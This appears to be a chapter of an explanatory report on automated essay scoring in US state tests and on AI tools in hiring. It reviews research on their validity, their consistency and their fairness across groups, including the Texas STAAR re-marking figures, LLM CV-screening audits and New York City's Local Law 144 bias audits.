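Texas has used automated scoring for most written answers in its state school tests (STAAR) since December 2023. Test results count towards schools' A-to-F ratings, and low ratings can lead the state to take over a district. After a redesign, the tests had six to seven times as many written questions, and the state estimated that marking them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

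The scoring program, which is not a general-purpose LLM, learns to predict human scores from about 3,000 answers that people have already marked (The Texas Tribune, 2024). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the program scores every answer, and about a quarter then go to people, whose score is final. These include a random 10%, answers with unusual features, and those for which the program's estimated confidence is lowest. In spring 2024, 72% of 9.7 million reading and language arts answers received only a machine score. The agency reports that all 24 questions met its standards for agreement with human markers on the random sample. That sample is a sound basis for a check, but the testing programme carried out the evaluation itself.

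The number of zeros made school leaders suspicious. The teachers' union Texas AFT pointed out that about 80% of written answers in one English exam got zero in autumn 2023, the first round scored by machine, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people marked them all. The agency replied that many autumn candidates were retaking a test they had failed. In Dallas, the superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on the grade, were scoring zero. The marking rules may explain some of the zeros. An essay with a central idea can still get zero for its ideas if it is poorly organised and developed, and it then automatically gets zero for spelling and grammar.

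A group of Texas school districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 tests. They lost on appeal in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The state had called testing experts, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who advises Texas on its tests and defended automated scoring as accurate. The districts offered no expert evidence, only administrators' concerns about odd results, which the court held could not show that the tests were unreliable. The court was deciding whether the districts could sue the education commissioner at all, so it did not independently find that the scores were accurate.

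Districts can also pay for a human to re-mark a test. In 2025 Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At one high school, seven students went from failing English to passing, which allowed one of them to stay in a sports class with the basketball team. Statewide, scores changed on about 28% of 21,600 re-marked tests.

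These percentages don't give the program's error rate. Districts request re-marks for tests whose scores look too low, partly because they pay $50 whenever a score stays the same. The agency also never lowers a score on review, so the figures leave out every case in which the human would have given a lower one. Humans, not the program, first marked some of the tests. The appeal court also observed that a re-mark shows that two markers disagreed without showing which was right.

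The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Re-marking raised 85% of about 450 third-grade scores from Dallas, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade re-marks raised the score. Districts had the same reasons to be selective in every grade, so selection alone is unlikely to explain why third grade stands out so much. That year's third-grade scoring may have been faulty, and an independent re-mark of a random sample, in which scores could fall as well as rise, could settle the question.

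In December 2025, re-marking raised the scores of 38 schools in Arlington, and at least one school's rating rose from F to D, The Austin Chronicle reported. But higher scores after re-marking don't always mean that the automated program made mistakes. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported on a review that had raised the scores of 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, and the agency said that its automated program had marked none of the answers involved.

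### Massachusetts

Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault in 2025 led to incorrect AI scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's MCAS tests. Nobody disputes that the scores were wrong. The state education department described the errors as affecting an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

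According to a summary of the Boston.com report, a teacher in Lowell discovered the problem in mid-July while checking preliminary results. One essay had a score of 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays, checked random batches of others, and had resolved the problem by early August.

The fault affected fewer than one essay in 500, so it would hardly have changed kappa for the whole test. A random check of 1,000 essays would have included about two of the faulty ones. Errors this rare are found mainly when someone who knows the student's work sees the essay and the score together, or when a person also marks every essay. Government Technology reported in March 2026 that New Jersey had been moving away from having both a machine and a person mark each piece of writing. The state is therefore giving up the second of these safeguards.

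## Do AI judgments in hiring pick people who do the job well?

An exam board can usually check an AI's mark only against another marker's opinion, but an employer can check a hiring score against the work people go on to do. Yet much of the research on AI in hiring relies on outcomes that are easier to obtain, such as job offers, passed interviews or a new job on a LinkedIn profile.

### The validity coefficient

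The validity coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how well a hiring score works. It is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. At r = 0 the scores contain no information about performance, and at r = 1 they predict it exactly.

To see what the values in between are worth, suppose that half of all applicants would succeed in a job and that the firm hires the half with the highest scores. If scores and performance have a joint normal distribution, in which both follow bell curves and performance tends to rise in a straight line with the score, the share of hires who succeed is

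share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from splitting performance into a part that the score predicts and a part that it misses:

performance = r × score + √(1 − r²) × everything else

A graph can show each applicant's score on the horizontal axis and everything else that affects job performance on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations from the average. The applicants form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The firm hires the applicants in the right half, which spans 180°, and the hires who succeed fill a wedge of 90° + arcsin(r), where r is the correlation between score and job performance. At r = 0.5 the wedge is 120°, so 67% of hires succeed. At r = 0.3 about 60% succeed, compared with 50% under random hiring.

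The same score is more useful to a firm that hires a smaller share of its applicants. If the correlation between scores and job performance (r) is 0.3 and Ruth's firm hires the top 30 of 250 applicants, about 70% of those 30 will succeed.

Estimating r is difficult because firms have performance data only for the people they hired. If a firm hired on the score, its recruits all have fairly high scores, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much. They estimated r at 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, compared with the 0.51 that the field had cited since 1998. The table gives some of their estimates, with the share of successful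 hires that the formula implies.

| Selection method | r | Share of hires who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Mental ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |

How well an AI assessor compares with human recruiters depends on how the recruiters interview. Recruiters who chat with candidates as they please do only slightly better than chance, so a modestly accurate AI could match them. Recruiters who ask every candidate the same job-related questions and rate the answers on a fixed scale are much harder to beat.

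### Choosing the stronger CV

An AI assessor has to recognise which CV has the better qualifications before its scores can predict performance. Castleman and colleagues' test with pairs of CVs, introduced in the opening section, rests on two axioms. A valid screener must prefer a candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and more, and it must treat candidates with the same relevant qualifications as equal.

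Castleman and colleagues started from 186 real job advertisements in 25 categories. For each job, LLMs wrote a CV with exactly the required qualifications, then made weaker versions by removing some of them and stronger versions by adding qualifications the employer preferred. They also reworded CVs without changing the qualifications, to create equal pairs. The models being tested could choose either candidate or abstain. When one candidate was better, choosing the weaker one was an error called an "unjustified selection", and abstaining was an error called an "unjustified abstention". When the candidates were equal, choosing either one was an error.

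Claude Sonnet 4, one of the nine models, chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. Many of the others scored below 95% and made more mistakes when the two CVs were similar. Larger and newer models generally did better. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better still. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote some of the CVs, which could have made them easier for it to judge.

The models did worse when two candidates were equally qualified, often picking a winner when they should have abstained. An employer who wants a ranked list forces the software to rank equal candidates anyway. Irrelevant details then determine who comes first, and in some of the tests these included signs of a candidate's race or sex.

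A high score on this test is also easier to get than a good hiring record, because one real applicant rarely has everything another has and more. Ruth has an accounting degree but no experience, while another applicant might have four years as a bookkeeper but no degree. The axioms don't determine which of them is better, and only data on how such people perform could show which one would do the job better.

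*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (September 2026) examined whether a model still prefers the same candidates when their CVs are written differently. It used 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. Every candidate had a CV in bullet points and four other versions: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose and one with the kind of jumbled layout that results when software extracts text badly. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts.

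The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but the result changed in 29.6% of its comparisons when both CVs appeared in a different style. Across the LLMs in the main results, this share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

These percentages measure how often decisions changed, not how often they were wrong. A change can correct a mistake or turn a tie into a slight preference. In one in five of the original pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, so changing their order does little harm. All the models were publicly downloadable and small, with at most eight billion parameters. An employer using a leading model would probably get better rankings, but it is unclear whether they would also be more stable, since the most accurate model in the study was not the most stable. Two keyword-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions,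 but they identified the stronger candidate less than half the time.

### Interviews conducted by AI

In the largest experiment on AI interviews, people still judged the answers, so its results cannot show whether AI judges answers well. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the experiment, which was run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer that spoke with applicants by phone, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

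The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. These were the results for the applicants who did not have a choice:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
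|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Stayed a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

In relative terms, AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. In a survey, 48% of the company's recruiters predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and 13% predicted that they would raise it.

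The last row of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows that people who started the job after an AI interview were no more likely to stay a month than those who started after a human interview. More AI-interviewed people were still there after a month only because more of them had started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, reports that AI-interviewed people who accepted an offer and started work were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure is correct for everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

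The result is still good for the employer. The company made more offers, and the additional hires did not leave faster, so the AI interviews probably helped recruiters find suitable people they would otherwise have missed. Starting the job is also some evidence of suitability, because new hires must first pass the client's checks and complete training.

The transcripts suggest why offers increased. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. Human interviewers more often ended a conversation early because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement. However, 7% of the AI interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI.

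The higher offer rate could also come partly from having someone else ask the questions, whether a machine or a colleague, because recruiters had conducted the human interviews they judged but had taken no part in the AI interviews. They rated AI interviews slightly higher, at 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90, but gave those ratings less weight in their decisions and relied more on the language test. An experiment in which recruiters also judged interviews conducted by other recruiters could separate the effect of using AI from the effect of having someone else ask the questions.

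When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience was probably one reason, since the AI could interview them at any hour, including right after the invitation. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. An employer that offers a choice therefore can't assume that the interviewer caused a difference in results between the two groups.

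One month in a call centre is a short time, and people can stay in a job they do badly. The 2025 version of the study included no measure of how well the hires worked. A September 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the productivity of hired workers did not decline. For the hires with performance data, who were only some of the total, this rules out the worry that AI interviews favour people who interview well but work badly. It doesn't show that the AI-interviewed hires were better at the job.

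### AI reports for recruiters

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was titled *Better Together*) reports experiments in which an AI interviewed and assessed candidates, while people still chose whom to shortlist. The system came from micro1, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company. It interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs, and writes a report that rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior".

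In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs, and 1,108 of them completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw only a candidate's CV and an automatic CV score, while others also saw the AI report. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. They passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated gain of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

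The second experiment put the AI interview into the normal process for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. Shortlisted candidates from the AI process had a pass rate in the final interview 20 percentage points higher than those from the ordinary process. The standard error was 11.8 points, so this result is compatible with no gain, although it agrees with the first experiment. Only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the AI interview, so any gain could also come partly from those applicants being more motivated. The first experiment avoids this problem because all its candidates had completed the interview before recruiters saw them.

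The reports seem to have helped by exposing unsupported claims. About 21% of candidates who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill that the AI rated as "Not Familiar". An independent expert who watched 60 of the recordings agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown any ability in a skill. This is good evidence that the AI can detect whether someone knows a programming language, but weaker evidence that it can tell a junior programmer from a senior one, because the expert did not have to make that distinction.

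The AI report improved predictions most for candidates with short careers. Aka and colleagues used the company's past records to predict who would pass a final interview. A model using conventional information, such as the CV, rated a junior candidate who had passed above one who had failed 62% of the time. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For more senior jobs the increase was smaller, from 78% to 86%, probably because an experienced candidate's CV already contains more useful information.

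Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on retention or productivity after hiring. Passing a final interview means a hiring manager approved of the candidate, but interviews are also imperfect predictors of job performance. If the AI and the managers both reward the same fluent way of talking about technical work, the report could raise the pass rate without leading to better hires.

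Their LinkedIn data give less support to the AI's judgments. Five months later, 23% of the candidates who had passed the AI interview reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had failed it, so passing made little difference. The figure was 16% for those who had never completed the interview, which Aka and colleagues read as a sign that they were looking less hard for work. Of the candidates recruiters had shortlisted, 41% reported a new job, though some of them may have got the job they were interviewing for.

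### AI scores and recruiters' scores

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human scores for the same interviews. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Some applicants only had to confirm that they were still interested. Others had to record answers to five questions alone, or answer the same questions in a live online interview with a person.

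Recorded interviews put many applicants off. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those asked to make a recording. The 68% is a rough figure because the live group had only 94 people. Telling applicants that an AI, rather than a person, would score the recording lowered completion by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance, so most of the loss came from the recording itself. In a follow-up survey, people with relevant skills thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected more competition.

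Strong candidates dropped out as well as weaker ones. Among applicants with CV scores in the top 10%, 92% continued when they only had to confirm their interest, compared with 44% when they had to complete a recording. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete one. A better scoring method may not make up for this loss, because an employer with half as many applicants has to hire from further down the ranking to fill the same number of jobs.

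Avery and colleagues obtained scores from professional recruiters and from the interview platform's commercial AI for 1,019 applicants who completed a recording. The AI transcribes each recording and ignores the voice and face. A language model based on RoBERTa, which predates current LLMs, extracts features from the text. Another model, which the company trained on over 125,000 interviews with expert ratings, converts these features into a score from 0 to 5. The recruiters used the same scale and criteria.

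About a year later, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the candidates and checked whether they had a new job or role. About 44% of the candidates did. Candidates with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. These figures imply that if an employer had picked the top half by AI score, about 50% of those picked would have had a new job or role, compared with about 47% if it had used the recruiters' scores.

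Both scores were weak predictors of whether people found a new job. The AI score explained 2.0% of the variation and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%, equivalent to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08. These correlations are not directly comparable with Sackett and colleagues' estimates, which concern job performance and include statistical adjustments.

In their abstract, Avery and colleagues call the AI a "substantially" better predictor, which is strong wording for the evidence. When they put both scores into one analysis of new jobs, the gap between them was significant only at the 10% level. The gap was clearer for holding a senior job, but they had not registered that outcome in advance. That outcome also includes people who were already senior when they applied, so the AI may have been recognising experience more than predicting success.

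Most candidates had a score from only one recruiter, while the AI had learned from many experts, but this probably explains only a little of the AI's advantage. For 100 candidates whom all four recruiters scored, the recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with one another. At that level of agreement, averaging four recruiters' scores would raise their correlation with new jobs from about 0.08 to 0.09. The recruiters also seem to have formed an opinion early. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with those for each later answer, and the later scores added almost nothing to the prediction. The AI's scores for different answers were less alike, and each additional answer improved its prediction.

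The AI and the recruiters would have shortlisted different people. Men made up 42% of the AI's top 10% and 63% of the recruiters'. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander candidates made up 42% of the AI's top 10% and 30% of the recruiters'. Avery and colleagues found no difference between these groups and others, or between men and women, in how well the scores predicted later jobs. It is impossible to tell from the shortlists alone whether the AI favoured some candidates or the recruiters undervalued them.

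Finding a job also shows only that an employer chose the person, not that the person does the job well. Other employers may favor the same candidates as the AI, or even use it themselves. More than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used this interview platform at the time. If the same software helped to decide who got the later jobs, its scores would predict who got them even if the scores were unrelated to ability. The same caution applies to the commercial CV-scoring tool that Avery and colleagues also tested. A rise of one standard deviation in its score was associated with a 4.3-point higher chance of a new job, and with no difference in seniority.

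### Evidence on job performance

The best evidence that machine scoring predicts job performance comes from older, purpose-built systems. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016 against two American standards for hiring tests: the federal government's Uniform Guidelines of 1978 and the principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Both require a selection method to be related to the job and to produce reliable scores.

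An employer can show that a method is job-related by correlating its scores with performance. Campion cites studies in which machine scores of job applications predicted schoolteachers' performance and turnover, and machine scores of interviews predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance workers. The correlations were about as large as those for mental ability tests, which Campion puts at 0.20 before statistical adjustment and 0.40 after. By the formula above, the share of successful hires would be 56% or 63%, respectively. The lower figure is safer, because the adjusted correlation comes from a 2007 source, before Sackett and colleagues challenged the usual adjustments.

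The standards also allow an employer to show that a method measures knowledge and skills that the job requires. An employer could show this for a program that marks an applicant's written reply to a difficult customer if the job consists of writing such replies. Campion reports that machine scores agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another, with a correlation of around 0.60. The review also finds that machine scoring did not increase adverse impact (markedly lower selection rates for some groups) and sometimes reduced it slightly.

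Campion concludes that the evidence is strong enough to support using machine scoring, while calling the research "not yet definitive". That seems reasonable for a system that has been tested against performance in the job it is used for. The argument that machines are "incapable of subjectivity and bias" goes too far for models trained on human ratings.

It is also unclear how far Campion's case extends to current LLMs. The performance studies used models trained for hiring, often with data on earlier workers' performance. A recruiter who asks a general-purpose LLM to rate a CV has no comparable evidence that its ratings predict job performance.

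Most employers would struggle to fill this gap with their own data. If the true correlation between scores and job performance were 0.20, Ruth's firm would need performance ratings for about 100 recruits before it could expect to distinguish the result from zero, and more if it had hired only high scorers. A firm that hires ten accountants a year would need a decade to collect that many ratings, and the software would change many times in that period. The firm could pool its data with similar firms, or rely on the vendor's studies if they covered accountants and the current version of the software. Hiring a few applicants with lower scores would also help by widening the range of scores in the data.

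## Do AI assessors treat groups of candidates equally?

A score that predicts job performance fairly well on average can still disadvantage women, disabled applicants or people who write in a second language. One form of this is adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it.

US federal agencies usually check for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule. Suppose a firm's software passes 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the impact ratio:

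impact ratio = 20% / 30% = 0.67

Agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact, but it isn't proof of illegal discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace discrimination laws, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

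The ratio can mislead because it does not account for the number of applicants. A firm that passes 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women also has a ratio of 0.67, but passing one more woman would have made the rates equal. With 200 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more only about 2% of the time.

### Tests of fairness that can conflict

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates. An employer could instead compare error rates, by checking whether the software rejects the same share of good candidates in each group. Or it could send the software two CVs that differ only in the candidate's name and see whether the decision changes.

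Suppose the law requires a qualification for the job, and 60 of the 200 men and 40 of the 200 women have it. Software that passes only these 100 people makes no errors and treats a man and a woman with the same CV alike, but its impact ratio is still 0.67. To equalize the selection rates by passing 50 men and 50 women, the firm would have to reject ten qualified men and pass ten unqualified women. It would then be rejecting one in six qualified men and no qualified women.

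Software that deducts points for a career gap takes the same number from a man and a woman with the same gap, so changing the name on a CV doesn't change the score. But if more of the women have taken time off to raise children, and people with gaps do the job just as well, the software will reject a larger share of the capable women than of the capable men.

Which test matters most depends on why the selection rates differ. A legal requirement for the job is a good reason for a difference, unlike a career gap that doesn't affect performance. In practice, the choice of test also depends on the available data. Comparing selection rates requires only a count of who passed, but comparing error rates requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, which firms almost never know. Researchers can invent matched CVs, which is probably why so much research on LLMs uses them.

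### Audits with matched CVs

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymous CVs from a public collection and filled in each one twelve ways, once for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker was "understanding" and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was "technical" and a "technical lead". Five LLMs estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training.

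Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or from $756 to $2,715 a year. Telling the models to act as an expert trained in fairness did not consistently reduce the gap.

Since the male and female versions used different descriptions, Keita and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 300 CVs and four models to separate the effect of the name from that of the wording. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% for three of the models, while GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect. In the expert role, only one model showed a clear effect, of 2.0%. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight cases, whether the name was male or female. The effect of the name is clearly unequal treatment. The effect of the wording is harder to judge, because "technical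 lead" may also reflect a candidate's experience.

Differences between ethnic groups depended on the model. Keita and colleagues made 30 comparisons between groups for each model in the recruiter role, and found significant differences in 19 for GPT-3.5 and in none for Llama. The ethnic cues were also uneven, because the models, when asked, correctly identified the candidate's group almost every time in the Asian, Black, Hispanic and Arab versions but only 8% of the time in the White versions.

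The study has no human comparison group, and most of its models are old by late-2026 standards. It also asked for a salary without naming a vacancy, so it cannot show who would have got an interview.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested the interview decision. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and asked whether to call each one. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 of the pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap was

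(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of White names. None of the later models significantly favoured White names. Some showed no clear gap, and the others favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

A small average gap between groups can hide a larger effect on individuals. If GPT-3.5 had favoured each group in 698 pairs, the gap would have been zero, but equally qualified candidates would still have received different decisions in 1,396 pairs.

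### Why the studies disagree

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that developers' efforts to train models against discrimination first overcorrected and then brought them closer to neutral. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study did not test it.

Results also depend on what the model is asked. The DeepSeek model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* was 2.1 points more likely to call women than men for interviews, while the one that Keita and colleagues tested estimated salaries 2.0% to 2.3% higher for men. The two studies may have used different versions, but a single model could also favor women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. The format of the answer can matter too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study that reviews earlier audits, describes a replication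 by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage. Switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the name did, and none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

Prompts have a similar effect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer that tests a model without such details may therefore miss bias that appears with the prompt it uses in hiring.

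Averages can also hide opposite effects within a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises an audit of over 360,000 CVs in which leading LLMs gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. A study that combined Black men and women could have found little or no bias. The paper also describes a 2024 audit of embedding models, which match CVs to jobs by comparing vectors. These models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An employer that uses an embedding model to find candidates and an LLM to rank them could therefore have opposite biases at the two stages.

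These results don't support a general claim that AI favours or disfavours a group. An employer has to test its own model with its own prompt on the decision it will make, and repeat the test after an update. It has to check accuracy separately, because a program that picks at random would pass every test for bias. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

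### Comparisons with human recruiters

Human recruiters discriminate too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. In such experiments, researchers send employers matched applications from invented candidates and count the replies.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* takes its human comparison from one of these experiments, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. Within the same employer, White names received replies 1.6 percentage points more often than Black names. GPT-3.5 favored White names by a larger margin, while the later models mostly favored Black names. The comparison is approximate because the firms chose from real pools of applicants and had limited time for interviews, while the LLMs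 judged each candidate alone and could accept everyone.

Gaps in percentage points can also mislead when the overall rates differ. In a 2004 American experiment, résumés with White names received 50% more replies than those with Black names. The gap was only about 3.2 points because employers replied to so few applicants, but the impact ratio was 1/1.5, or 0.67. If an LLM selected 80% of White candidates and 76.8% of Black candidates, the gap would again be 3.2 points, but the ratio would be 0.96.

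A fairer comparison gives people and machines the same candidates. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, gave 277 GPT-4o-mini agents the same choices that 277 recruiters in Ecuador had made in 2020. Each recruiter and agent chose between two candidates for each of ten jobs. The candidates had similar education, experience and age, and most pairs differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they had migrated from Venezuela. Abril and colleagues then measured how closely each recruiter or agent followed the agents' majority choice.

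The average recruiter scored 1.77 standard deviations below the average agent and only 0.30 above a group that chose at random. Asking agents to imitate particular recruiters narrowed but did not close the gap. Abril and colleagues argue that a coin toss is fair when two candidates are equally good, and that many recruiters came closer to a coin toss than the AI did. A consistent preference means that the same candidate loses every time, whereas a candidate judged by inconsistent recruiters has another chance at the next firm.

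But agreement with the AI is a poor measure of fairness. A recruiter who always preferred men would look random on this scale if the AI's choices had nothing to do with gender. The candidates were only roughly matched, so the AI may also have been choosing consistently on small differences in experience. The main results show how predictable the choices were, but not which groups the AI favoured. Avery and colleagues' AI put more women and minority candidates near the top than the recruiters did, but this does not show whose scores were fairer.

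Human and machine bias can also combine. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when its bias was moderate. Keeping a person in charge may therefore do little to correct a biased score.

### Second-language writing, accents and disability

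In essay exams, an AI's marks are usually compared with those of human examiners. A board can subtract the examiners' average mark from the AI's average mark for each group of students and see whether the differences match. Close agreement across the whole exam can hide a gap for one group. If a tenth of the students write in a second language and the AI gives them one mark less than the examiners do, but gives everyone else the same marks as the examiners, its average for the whole exam will be only 0.1 marks below theirs.

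In the marking studies described earlier, LLMs marked learners' grammar more harshly than people did and rewarded complex sentences. Both tendencies could lower second-language writers' marks, but neither study shows that they do. Kucia and colleagues had no native speakers' essays for comparison, and Corsi and colleagues measured features of the writing but not students' language backgrounds.

Whether a lower mark is unfair depends on what the exam is for. Bad grammar should lower the mark on an English test. But if Ruth's economics essay had made the same argument with a learner's mistakes, it should have received the same mark for economics. A board could check this by adding typical learners' errors to good essays and having both the AI and the examiners mark both versions. This would also show whether the examiners share the AI's bias, which comparing average marks would not.

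Spoken interviews add another source of error if the transcription software mishears some accents more often than others. An AI that scores only a transcript, like the one in Avery and colleagues' study, cannot mark down an accent directly, but it would score garbled versions of those candidates' answers. An employer could check for this by having people transcribe a sample of the recordings and having the AI score the new transcripts. Even a perfect transcript shows dialect, and Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which LLMs suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

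In a 2024 study, GPT-4 ranked a CV lower after researchers added disability-related awards, even though an award should normally help a candidate. A version of GPT-4 customised with diversity principles was less biased. People show the same kind of bias. A review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020 found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive applicants was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. Interviews can create further barriers that a CV test misses. For example, a candidate who stammers may say less in a fixed time, which gives the AI less to score.

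### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Covered employers must have an independent auditor test their software every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative process or an accommodation.

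The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These ratios compare the share of each group that passes or, if the software gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The audit sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

Comparing groups at the median score can be a poor guide to how they fare at the cutoff a firm uses. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-curve scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 45% of that group and 55% of the other score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the firm interviews only the top 12%, as Ruth's did, it will take about 9.5% of the lower-scoring group and 14.5% of the other, and the ratio will fall to 0.66.

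Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons involving race or ethnicity, and none from comparing men with women alone.

The audits do not cover age or disability, and an auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor may pool data from several employers, so a firm can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The law allows test data when there are not enough real data, and one audit made up the shortfall with randomly generated scores.

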